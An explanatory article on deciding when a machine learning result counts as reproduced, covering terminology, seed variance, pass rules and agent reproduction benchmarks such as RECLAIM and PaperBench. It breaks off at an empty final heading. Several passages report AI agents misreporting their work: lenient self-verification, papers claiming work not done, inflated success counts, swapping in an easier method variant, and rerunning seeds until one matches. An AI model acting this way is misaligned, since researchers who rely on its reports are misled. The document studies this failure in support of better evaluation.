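# Deciding When a Machine Learning Result Counts as Reproduced

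## What is being judged when an ML result is reproduced

In machine learning (ML), programs learn a task from data. Most ML papers report experimental results as numbers, such as the share of images a program labels correctly. Reproducing such a result means obtaining it again, either by running the released code or by rebuilding the method from its description. The new number seldom matches the old one exactly, so someone has to decide whether it is close enough. That depends on how much the result varies even when the experiment is done correctly.

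During training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on example data. A test metric, such as accuracy, measures how well the trained model does on data kept out of training. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, and a seed is the number that starts the sequence of these choices. A baseline is an older or simpler method that the authors run on the same test for comparison.

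Researchers used to judge reproductions only by hand, one paper at a time. They now also judge them in bulk with reproduction benchmarks, which test whether an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and work through a long task by itself) can reproduce published results. The agent receives a paper, sometimes the authors' code, and a budget of computing time. It runs experiments and submits its results, and a grader, usually another language model, compares them with the paper's. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) withheld the authors' code and reran every submission on a fresh machine, which separates real results from numbers that the agent typed in. A language model then marked the outcome against a checklist that one of the original paper's authors had helped to write. A submission's replication score is the weighted share of checklist items it satisfies.

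Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, picked one number from each of 100 papers and asked four agents to obtain it within a tolerance. Their grader confirmed 73 reproductions in 400 attempts. In another 76, the agent carried out the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. The researchers had no human runs on the same machines, so they could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or whether the seed and the hardware had changed the number. If all 76 of those attempts counted as reproductions, the success rate would be 37% instead of 18%.

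### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new data

People use "reproducing" for activities that test different things. A second team can rerun the released code on the same data, which checks whether they produce the number in the paper. It can write its own code from the paper's description and run it on the same data, which checks whether the description is complete and whether the result depended on a bug in the original code. Or it can collect new data to test whether the finding holds beyond the original experiment.

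Rebuilding is the harder of the two checks on the original data, and researchers disagree about its value. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that released code may contain mistakes, which a rerun would repeat. David Donoho and his co-authors had argued in 2009, in a passage Barba (2018) quotes in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, that when a rebuilt program gives a different answer, nobody can find out why without comparing the two sets of code and data in detail. Both points hold for AI agents. If an agent rebuilds a method and gets a different number, a grader without the authors' code has little to trace the discrepancy with.

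The words "reproduce" and "replicate" don't settle what is being judged. Barba found that some fields use them interchangeably, while others distinguish them but disagree about which word has which meaning. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Under its 2016 rules, "replicated" meant that a different team had obtained the result with the authors' materials, and "reproduced" meant that the team had built everything itself. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions, so a "reproduced" badge from 2019 means what a "replicated" badge means today.

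The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a multidisciplinary US committee, draws the line differently, by requiring the same data and code for reproducibility and new data for replicability. Under these definitions, a team that writes new code and runs it on the original public dataset does neither, yet this is what an agent does when it gets a paper without code. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) gives this case a name, and Pineau and colleagues give it a different one.

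| What the second team does | ACM, since 2020 | National Academies | Pineau and colleagues | Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the authors' code on the same data | reproduced | reproducibility | reproducible | dependent reproducibility |
| Writes new code for the same data | replicated | no term | robust | independent reproducibility |
| Uses new data | no separate term | replicability | replicable; generalisable if the analysis also changes | direct replicability |

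In ML, the word "reproducibility" is used even more broadly. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) sorted 101 papers on what their authors called reproducibility, or a near-synonym, into eight topics. Only 16.8% dealt mainly with a different team rerunning the original code on the original data. The largest group, 19.8%, was about how to choose between competing models.

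Here, reproduction means obtaining a paper's result again by rerunning the code or rebuilding the method. Both count because both end by comparing a newly measured number with the published one. Tests on new data raise other questions, so they don't count as reproduction here. The word "replication" appears only in names and in the phrase "replication score".

### Why the numbers need not be equal

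ACM asks for the measurement to be obtained again "with stated precision", and the National Academies ask for "consistent results", so neither official definition requires an identical number. How closely a reproduced figure should match the original depends on why the two differ.

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one of RECLAIM's targets, will serve as an example throughout. It proposes a way to adapt CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on devices too small for the usual training method. The method tries small changes and tracks which ones help, without computing the exact gradients that ordinary training uses to determine which way to move each weight. With 16 labelled examples per class, it reached 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images sorted by land use.

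This experiment uses randomness at several points. The program draws its starting values from a normal distribution and passes them through a random matrix. In the first stage it samples a population of candidate solutions, and in the second it changes the weights slightly in random directions to estimate which direction lowers the loss. A different seed changes all of these draws, so the finished model labels some of the test images differently.

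Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, describe the outcome of any attempt with a short equation, which they adapted from the science of measurement:

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the number the attempt produces. μ (mu) is the expected result, the average that would emerge from repeating the specified experiment faithfully without end. D is the systematic shift, a difference from μ that persists across runs because something was done differently, such as training for fewer steps or using the wrong version of the data. ε (epsilon) is run-to-run variation, which differs each time and averages out to zero.

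The published score is also a single draw with its own ε, so the gap between a faithful attempt and the published score includes chance variation from both. If the two scores are independent and equally variable, that gap is typically about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) the distance between the attempt and μ. The published score can also have a systematic shift if the authors ran something other than what they described. On seven of RECLAIM's papers, Salunkhe and colleagues found a released configuration file or model description with a setting that differed from the one in the paper.

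Nobody can observe μ directly, but repeated runs can estimate it. Suppose that a trusted team repeats the SharpZO experiment five times with different seeds and measures these accuracies:

78.9, 79.8, 78.2, 80.1, 79.0

These five reference runs are invented for this example. Their average, 79.2, is the best available estimate of μ, and the highest and lowest are 1.9 points apart. The example also uses an invented baseline with an accuracy of 76.0. The real baselines are further from the method. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues that used the same version of CLIP, the best baseline on EuroSAT was an earlier method called ZIP, at 74.19.

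A test of strict equality would reject all five reference runs, even though each is assumed to be correct. It could also accept a run that is wrong. An agent that skips part of the training might lower its expected result by 0.8, gain 1.02 by chance from run-to-run variation, and report exactly 79.42. Wang and colleagues therefore check how the agent obtained its number as well as how close the number is.

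ZIP is a real example of how large a systematic shift can be. Its published accuracy on EuroSAT was 64.60, with a cap of 5,000 queries to the model. Yang and colleagues reran it with a higher cap and got 74.19. The difference of almost ten points is about five times the whole spread of the invented reference runs. More seeds would not close the gap, because averaging over runs shrinks ε but does not change D.

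In the same rerun, accuracy on a set of flower images fell instead, from 92.30 to 73.00. A larger budget hardly explains such a large drop, so something else probably differed too. Yet the average over all 11 datasets rose only from 70.57 to 70.98, so anyone who compared only the averages would have concluded that the results agreed.

### Counting papers as reproduced or not

Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, had been implementing other people's methods for his own software library. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he reviewed his attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He worked without the authors' code and excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded. He counted each paper as either reproduced or not, and 162 of them (63.5%) were.

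He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The standard for confirming a claim depended on its type. If a paper reported a speed-up in orders of magnitude, his code had to reach the same order, so a program that ran 300 times faster would confirm a claim of 700 times. For comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. As a last resort, he accepted a number that was within 10% of the published one or better than it. Where there were no numbers, as with generated images, he judged by eye.

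On the SharpZO target, the 10% rule would pass any accuracy above about 71.5. The invented baseline and ZIP's real 74.19 would both count as reproductions of SharpZO, though neither uses SharpZO's method. Raff reserved the rule for cases that nothing else could settle. It is much too loose for grading a single accuracy figure like this one.

Raff's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper was wrong. He contacted authors with questions about 50 papers, and he reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied but only one of the other 24. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, as Pineau and colleagues caution, but details missing from the papers must account for some of the failures. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. He was also the only person attempting the reproductions, so someone with a different background might have failed on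 different papers.

A recent study by Wang and colleagues separates the reasons for failure. Five people, with help from coding agents, independently tried to reproduce each of 1,463 results from 36 papers with released code. For 1,029 results (70.3%), the published score was compatible with the five new measurements. Another 183 experiments ran but gave incompatible numbers. Missing files or defective code prevented 186 reproductions, and limits on computing power or access prevented the remaining 65. The 70.3% is not comparable with Raff's 63.5%, because he counted whole papers and had no code to start from. Fewer than half of the 434 failures involved a disagreement about a number, which a yes-or-no verdict would not have shown.

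Raff (2021) came to doubt the yes-or-no judgment for a different reason. He had reproduced one paper only after four and a half years of intermittent work, and at any earlier date he would have had to record it as a failure. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, he proposed modeling the time until reproduction instead, with the statistics that medical researchers use for the time until a patient dies. On this view, a failed attempt shows only that the paper had not been reproduced after a certain number of days.

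He could recover dates for 90 of the 162 successes. These took 218.8 days on average, but the median was 53.5 because a few papers took years. He had no dates for the failures, so he assigned each the average and checked that using the median instead gave similar results.

Changing the measure changed at least one conclusion. A paper's year of publication made no difference in the yes-or-no data on whether it was reproduced, but in the timed data, papers published after 2005 took longer to reproduce. Raff read this as some support for talk of a reproducibility crisis. The evidence is weak because the times all come from one person and are in calendar days, which include any weeks he spent on other work.

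## Fixing the target and the pass rule before the run

Someone who has already seen a result can usually find a reasonable-looking rule that it satisfies. Suppose a rerun of SharpZO reaches 78.2%, 1.22 points below the published 79.42%. It fails with a tolerance of 1 point and passes with a tolerance of 1.5, and either tolerance is defensible. A pass therefore means little unless someone wrote the rule down before the run.

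The rule also has to say what it applies to. A full record covers:

- the configuration, meaning the model, the method and its settings
- the dataset and its split, meaning which examples serve for training and which for testing
- the metric
- the scope, such as one dataset or the average over eleven
- the reporting statistic: a single run, the mean over several seeds, or the best of several runs
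- the pass rule

Released code does not settle the configuration by itself, because it can conflict with the paper. The paper on TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time, sets a parameter called gamma to 0.9. The released training script never passes that value on, so it trains with a default of 0.5 and raises no error. An agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested noticed this, corrected the script and ran five seeds. The runs scored between 98.88 and 98.92, against a published 98.89. If the record had said only "run the authors' code", it would have been unclear whether the agent was allowed to make that correction. Wang and colleagues settle such conflicts in advance by giving the setup stated in the paper precedence over the code.

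They also state whether an attempt has to include training. For 398 of their 1,029 tasks, it is enough to evaluate a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained weights) that the authors released. The other 631 require the full procedure, including training, so evaluating someone else's checkpoint does not complete them.

### Why a best-of-five figure and a single run don't compare

The five invented reference runs for SharpZO average 79.2 and have a standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, of 0.76. Suppose that faithful runs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with these values. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best of five is

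79.2 + 1.16 × 0.76 ≈ 80.1

| Reporting statistic | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 79.2 | 0.76 |
| Mean of five runs | 79.2 | 0.34 |
| Best of five runs | 80.1 | 0.51 |

If a paper reports the best of five runs, a single faithful run will score 0.9 points lower on average, even though nobody has made a mistake. The new run has only a one in six chance of beating the published figure, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest. That chance is the same whether or not the scores follow a bell curve.

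The mismatch can also favor the agent. Suppose the paper reports a single run and the agent again skips part of the training, giving it an expected accuracy of 78.4. If it reports the best of five seeds, its expected figure rises to about 79.3, which nearly hides the mistake. Confusing a single run with a mean does less harm, because both have the same expected value. But a mean of five runs varies less than half as much as a single run, so a tolerance that suits such means would reject many faithful single runs.

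Wang and colleagues therefore treat the statistic a paper reports as part of the task. If the paper reports a mean over five seeds, each reference measurement is also a mean over five seeds, so five measurements take 25 runs.

Salunkhe and colleagues tell their agents to work out from the paper which kind of figure they are reproducing. If it is a mean, the agent has to run the same number of seeds. If it is the result of trying many settings and keeping the one that did best on validation data, the agent has to repeat the whole search and select in the same way. They warn the agents that "one lucky seed is not a reproduction". Their grading rules are more lenient, since a single unseeded run of a metric that varies can still earn 9 points out of 10, which counts as reproduced, if it lands within tolerance.

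### How RECLAIM defines a target

RECLAIM records each paper's target as a "match target" with five fields, which Salunkhe and colleagues fixed before any agent ran.

| Field | What it fixes | Entry for SharpZO |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The experiment that produces the value | A specified version of CLIP, EuroSAT, 16 labelled examples per class, and the method's settings |
| Metric | What to measure | Test accuracy in percent |
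| Value | The published score | 79.42% |
| Scope | The data or setting the value covers | EuroSAT test set |
| Kind of bar | The form of the pass rule | Point estimate |

It must be possible to get a match target's value by running its configuration and measuring its metric over its scope. A target is invalid if it pairs a speed-up of 2.37 times with a setting that cannot reach it, or an average over 19 benchmarks with a run on one of them. A language model drafted the match targets, and the researchers reviewed every field before they froze the dataset.

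What counts as success depends on the kind of target. For 62 of the 100 papers, the target is a point estimate, so the measured value has to be close to the published one. For 21, the method has to beat a baseline, and for 14 it has to meet a threshold. Of the other three targets, one is the size of an improvement, one is a range, and one has no kind recorded. The match target doesn't include a tolerance, so the grader uses the paper's if it states one and otherwise allows 5% either way on point estimates.

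The agent sees every field except the configuration, which it has to derive from the paper. This makes careful reading part of the test, but it also means the agent can run the wrong experiment. On one paper without released code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a different variant of the method from the one in the match target because it was easier to implement, and never measured the right one. The grader could see the substitution because the target was fixed before the run.

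RECLAIM uses the least compute-intensive configuration in the paper that still supports the central claim, rather than the largest model or full set of benchmarks that papers tend to emphasize. The SharpZO experiment takes about 13 minutes on one graphics processor. The agent has to run this experiment in full, on the whole test set. Because the paper reports a result for the small configuration, the agent's score can be compared with a published one, which would not be possible if the agent had shrunk the experiment itself.

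### What one number per paper can miss

Using one target number per paper makes the resources needed predictable and gives every agent the same test. It also prevents an agent from reproducing the three easiest results and leaving out the fourth. The drawback is that an agent can reproduce the number without reproducing the claim it supports.

An agent in the experiments of Salunkhe and colleagues tried to reproduce a result for LayerNorm Scaling, a small change to the layers of a language model. The metric was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The published scores were 25.76 with the change and 26.73 without it, an improvement of 0.97. The agent trained both versions and got 24.93 with the change and 25.07 without it, an improvement of only 0.14. The grader still recorded a reproduction, because the target was the published 25.76 and 24.93 is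 within 5% of it.

The unmodified model's 25.07 is also within 5% of the target, and closer to it than the modified model's score. Even the published baseline of 26.73 would pass if only the number counted. The verdict depends heavily on the choice of target. The agent would have passed narrowly if the target had been "the change lowers perplexity", but failed if it had been the size of the improvement. The agent trained each version with only one seed, so some of the shrinkage in the improvement may be due to chance.

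Checking more results per paper does not necessarily reveal a shrinking advantage over a baseline. Wang and colleagues selected about 41 results per paper, which protects against one unrepresentative choice. But they took only the scores of each paper's own methods, not the baselines, so they would also miss such a drop.

### Should an agent choose its own tolerance?

In both of these benchmarks, the researchers set the rules and the agents run the experiments. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave both jobs to the agent. They chose four papers that use machine learning to solve or discover equations in science, and had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, replicate each one three times without the authors' code. The agent listed the claims to reproduce and wrote an acceptance rule for each before it judged the output. It used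 the paper's tolerance if one was stated, and otherwise recorded which convention it chose and why.

The form of the rule depends on the claim:

- For a numerical claim, the rule names a measure of the discrepancy, its units and a tolerance.
- For a claim about a distribution, it compares properties such as the mean, the quantiles or the number of peaks, because two faithful runs will not draw identical samples.
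- For a structural claim, it names the pattern that has to appear, such as an ordering or the set of terms in a discovered equation.
- For a visual claim, it compares the two images, and the agent may use this form only where appearance is part of the claim.

A separate program rejects evidence of the wrong type, such as a similar-looking plot in support of a numerical claim. This has an advantage over using a single tolerance for every claim, because one of the four papers claims that a probability distribution has two peaks, and a percentage band around a published score could not test that.

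The agent marked all 158 of its targets as matched, but this is weaker evidence of reproduction than it seems, because the agent had chosen both the targets and the rules, and a queue of follow-up prompts told it to continue until everything matched. Its choices also varied between runs. It divided one paper into 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the other. Hans and Bilionis compared 50 claims across the repeated runs and found that the agent had used the same type of rule every time for only 36. For some claims, it set a numerical rule in one run and a structural one in another.

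The researchers then checked 39 of the numerical results against thresholds derived from the papers, and 37 passed. Of the two that failed, one had an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and the other 16.4% against a limit of 10%. The agent had accepted both under its own rules. The 10% limit was the researchers' judgment call, so the second failure is debatable, but accepting an error almost five times the limit is hard to defend. Because the agent accepted every result, its rules could differ from the researchers' only by being more lenient.

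Such leniency appears outside reproduction too. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 unsolved research problems each, along with conditions that scientists had set for a successful paper. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. The researchers examined the agents' working records and found that lenient self-verification was a recurring weakness. An agent could also end its own work by judging the submission complete. Seeing the conditions from the start did not make the agents apply them strictly.

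These were new research problems, which are harder than reproductions. The newest agents may also be better at checking their own work. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, while six of the nine agents never passed it. But Lee and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra as the grader, and it may have favored its own submissions.

An agent that has read the paper closely is well placed to draft a pass rule, especially for claims that are not single numbers, but the evidence is against letting it approve its own draft or decide whether it has passed. Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents both overcounted and undercounted their own successes. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions where the grader counted 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 where the grader counted 27. A person, or at least a separate grader, should fix the rule before the run and apply it afterwards.

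### When the result is better than the published one

A two-sided rule accepts only scores close to the published one, while a one-sided rule accepts any score at least as good. Wang and colleagues use two-sided rules for all their tasks, so an attempt that clearly beats the published score fails. They are testing whether the agent carried out the specified experiment, and a much better score suggests that it did something else.

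Many mistakes raise a score. Test examples can leak into the training data, or the agent can train for longer than in the original experiment or evaluate on an easier split. The rerun of ZIP with a higher query cap was not a mistake, but a one-sided rule would accept its EuroSAT score as a reproduction of the published one, even though the two scores came from different experiments.

One-sided rules can also be stricter than they look. If a SharpZO run has to reach 79.42 and faithful runs average 79.2, only about 39% of faithful runs will pass. A workable one-sided rule therefore needs a threshold somewhat below the published score. For example, one of RECLAIM's thresholds is 0.92 for TabDPT, a model that makes predictions from tables and has a published score of 0.933.

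A one-sided rule is right when the claim is a limit, for example that a system behaves safely in more than 90% of cases. It also suits errors measured against a known correct answer. In one of the papers that Hans and Bilionis used, a neural network recovers the coefficients of a known equation from data. In three runs, the agent's estimates of one coefficient were off by 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. The claim is that the network can recover the coefficient, so a smaller error supports it better. A rule that required an error close to the published one could accept at most one of these runs, and might reject the most accurate. A one-sided rule does not test whether the agent ran the same experiment, so that has to be checked separately, using the code and logs.

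### How a rule chosen afterwards goes wrong

A target set for a single run becomes easier to reach if the agent can repeat the run until one matches. The agent that skipped part of the training, and now has an expected accuracy of 78.4, has about a 9% chance of reaching 79.42 in a single run. If it keeps going and reports the first run that gets there, the chance rises to 37% within five runs and 61% within ten. Someone who sees only the reported run can't tell that there were others.

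Wang and colleagues require the human reproducers in their reference runs to fix any seeds and repetitions the paper leaves open before looking at scores. The reproducers may not repeat a valid measurement until it comes near the published value. They can replace a defective run, but they must keep a record of it and give a reason beyond its disagreement with the paper.

Widening the band has a similar effect. A tolerance of one point around 79.42 would pass 79% of faithful SharpZO runs and 49% of runs with shortened training. A tolerance of 1.5 points would pass 94% and 74%, respectively. The wider band may well be the better choice, since it wrongly fails fewer faithful runs. But someone who considers it only after a run narrowly fails will use it to turn failures into passes, and will never consider a narrower band after a run barely passes.

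Some changes after the run are legitimate, because the target itself can be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues instruct their grader never to relax the standard for a match, but allow it to correct a target that directly contradicts the paper, for instance by naming the wrong metric. The grader must note the discrepancy for a person to review. But it can see the agent's result when it makes the correction, so the result could still bias the correction. Regrading every agent's attempt at that paper under the corrected target would at least keep the change from helping only one agent.

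Debugging can bias the outcome even when the rule stays fixed. An agent that looks for mistakes only after a miss will remove the ones that push its score out of the band and keep the ones that push it in. It is safer to check the setup before the scored run. Salunkhe and colleagues found that when successful agents had to rebuild a method, they compared the rebuilt part with another number in the paper before committing computing time to it. At that stage the agent does not know whether it will hit the target, so the result cannot influence how hard it looks for errors.

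## Measuring how much a result varies between seeds

Setting a pass rule requires knowing how much faithful runs vary. A tolerance of one point passes 79% of faithful SharpZO runs if their standard deviation is 0.76, but would fail about six in ten if the standard deviation were 2. The most direct way to measure this variation is to repeat the experiment with different seeds.

### Which random choices a seed controls

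Programs produce random numbers with a fixed calculation, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. A seed controls only the choices that draw on that sequence. An experiment may use several separate random number generators, and some of its arbitrary choices don't use any.

| Random choice | What changes | When a fixed seed controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Where training starts | If the program sets the seed before it creates the model |
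| Data order | Which examples the model sees first | If the code that loads the data uses the seeded generator |
| Augmentation | Random changes to training examples, such as cropping an image | If the augmentation code uses the seeded generator |
| Data split | Which examples serve for training and which for testing | If the program draws the split itself; a published split leaves nothing to draw |
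| Hyperparameter search | Which settings, such as the size of the training steps, the search tries and keeps | If the search software accepts a seed; a person usually chooses the range |
| Sampling at test time | Which words a language model picks when several are likely | Mostly, if the model runs locally; less reliably through a provider |

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found it laborious to vary each source of variation alone. Their training library had one random number generator for the whole model, so they had to reseed it between setting the initial weights and training. Their search software accepted no seed, so they seeded the general-purpose generators underneath it. One of their five tasks still gave different results with every seed fixed, because of numerical differences that no seed controls. Results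 can also vary when a model is used through a provider's interface. The experiments in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sent a seed with each request, yet the provider's answers still varied.

The target determines which of these choices count as run-to-run variation. If the record names the split, every faithful run uses the same one. If a paper says only that it used 16 labelled examples per class, each team has to draw its own 16, and that draw adds to the spread in results.

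### A repeatable result need not be typical

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained a simulated drone to hover. Five runs with the same seed all scored 18.43 and ended with identical weights. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The same-seed runs show that the software repeats its calculations exactly, but not how the method performs with other seeds. If the researchers had fixed a seed that scores 16, all five same-seed runs would have scored 16.

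An agent that reruns released code with the released seed and gets exactly the published number has confirmed that the code produces that number. This is useful, but even five such reruns count as only one sample, because they all use the same seed. Estimating the expected result across seeds requires more runs with different seeds.

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 language-processing papers, and he counts fixing a single seed for replicability as one such use. He recommends optimizing the seed like any other setting. This may produce a better model, but it also makes the published score the best of several runs, and a single faithful run will usually score lower.

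### What five runs reveal about the spread

The five reference runs for SharpZO scored 78.9, 79.8, 78.2, 80.1 and 79.0, with a mean of 79.2. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 2.30. Dividing that sum by 4, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.76. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.34.

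The standard error describes how far the mean of five runs typically lands from the true expected result. More runs shrink it but not the standard deviation. Either one may appear after a "±" sign in a paper, often unlabeled. With five runs, anyone who mistakes a standard error for a standard deviation will think the runs vary less than half as much as they do.

Here the 95% confidence interval for the expected result runs from 78.3 to 80.1. The standard deviation is much less certain. The next table shows how far the true standard deviation could plausibly be from the measured 0.76, assuming the results are normally distributed.

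| Number of runs | 95% interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.39 to 4.77 |
| 5 | 0.45 to 2.18 |
| 10 | 0.52 to 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.63 to 0.94 |

The intervals extend further upwards because a few runs can easily give similar scores by chance. This happened on two tasks in the experiments for *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error. On both, the confidence interval for the mean score was wider with 20 seeds than with three.

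When several configurations vary by about the same amount between seeds, pooling their runs gives a more precise estimate of that variation with only a few runs of each. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) combines 26 five-minute training runs of eight slightly different recipes, with three to five runs each, into one estimate of the spread. If the recipes do have equal spread, that estimate is about as precise as one from 19 runs of a single recipe.

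Suppose an agent's runs average lower than the reference runs, and someone wants to know whether this is bad luck or a systematic shift. A standard approximation gives the number of runs that each side needs:

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation and Δ (delta) the size of the shift. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. With σ = 0.76 and a shift of one point, the formula gives 9, and a small correction for having to estimate σ makes it 10. A shift of half a point takes about 37 runs on each side. With only five on each side, the chance of detecting a one-point shift is about 45%. All of this rests on the uncertain σ: across the interval for five runs in the table, the number needed for a one-point shift goes from about 5 to about 75.

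Reducing each run's result to a yes or no increases the number of seeds needed to detect a difference. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two kinds of program that learn to solve small grid puzzles. Detecting a five-point difference in their success rates would take 43 seeds, while detecting the same difference in the share of runs that learned the task at all would take 369. Testing each trained program three times instead of once only lowers the 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from training.

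### What the large seed studies found

Some of the early warnings came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The program's actions determine what data it learns from, so a small difference early in training can grow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot run, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). That p-value is probably too small, because the test used whole learning curves, whose successive points are not independent, and because there are 126 ways to split ten runs in half. Still, there was a real risk of mistaking variation between seeds for a difference between algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018)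 points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games for *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They then drew smaller groups from these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and reported the median score across games. The researchers estimated that dealing with the uncertainty in that median would take 50 to 100 runs.

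They also found that the expected median across tasks depends on the number of runs per task. For one algorithm, the medians from 5 and from 100 runs differed by 0.03 on average, more than a third of its 0.08 lead over a competitor. A mean doesn't have this bias. A reproduction of a median should therefore use as many runs per task as the original paper did.

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much variance each source of randomness causes. On five tasks with images, text and proteins, they retrained the model 200 times for each source, reseeding that source and holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the data order caused about as much as the initial weights. The researchers also repeated whole hyperparameter searches, 20 times for each of three search methods, and the searches added about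 as much variance as the initial weights.

A common practice is to search for good settings once and then vary only the initial weights. On the task where this worked best, averaging many such runs estimated the method's performance no better than two runs of the full process, search included. Varying everything except the search was a much better compromise, and 100 runs took 21 hours instead of the 1,070 needed when the search was repeated each time. The finding about data matters less when the result being reproduced uses a fixed data split. The finding about searches still applies, because if an agent has to repeat the original search, the spread between seeds at one fixed setting will understate how much its result can vary.

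Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23, and the lowest and highest runs scored 89.01% and 90.83%. That range is about what 10,000 draws from a bell curve with the same standard deviation would produce, although a gap of 1.8 points would pass for real progress in this field. Longer training with 500 seeds raised the average but hardly narrowed the spread. On the larger ImageNet collection, 50 seeds gave standard deviations of about 0.1. The true variation is probably larger, because every run started from the same pretrained network.

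Picard worried mainly about selection. Researchers who keep adjusting and retraining a method are also trying out seeds without meaning to, and conferences favor the highest scores. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new way to train mathematical reasoning with its baseline. In the share of problems solved at the first attempt, the new method led by 1.0 point with seed 42 but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 with two other seeds. The main experiment used seed 42, the most favorable of the three. This would happen by chance a third of the time, so it is no evidence of a deliberate choice. Still, someone who reproduces the result with a new seed should expect a smaller lead. When each model had 256 attempts per problem, the new method led with all three seeds.

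### How much language models vary

Recent measurements on language models differ widely, and most use three seeds. Some of the standard deviations are small. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trains models to write code and reports up to 0.5 points for a 32-billion-weight model and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-weight one. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 for an agent trained for machine learning tasks. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports about 0.3, but for an average over 14 tests, which evens out some of the chance variation in each. With three runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value of almost 2.

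The spread can also differ between tests of the same model, so the spread on one test is a poor guide to the spread on another. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents devise the training for a small language model. With one of these agents, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.7 for scores on medical questions and 6.9 for scores on coding.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured variation between seeds only after they had spent weeks interpreting small differences between versions of their training data. They were training existing models to reason in Greek. When they retrained one configuration with new seeds, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any difference they had been trying to explain. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. In the lowest-scoring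 run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so part of the drop came from formatting errors. Other properties varied little between seeds; all three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was of similar length.

Those models always picked the most likely next word, so the variation came from training. Most reasoning models pick words at random in proportion to their probability, so even a finished model scores differently each time. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine such models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 and 40 questions. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is hard to accept as a standard deviation, because the score on 30 independent answers can't have one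 above 9.1 points, so it may describe a range. Even at 8 points, a single pass through a test is almost useless for judging a reproduction. The researchers advise at least ten passes, which would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that averages of five passes can still differ noticeably on another 30-question test.

More evaluation passes make the score of one trained model more precise, but they don't measure how a retrained model would score, which matters when training is part of what is being reproduced.

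### When runs either succeed or fail

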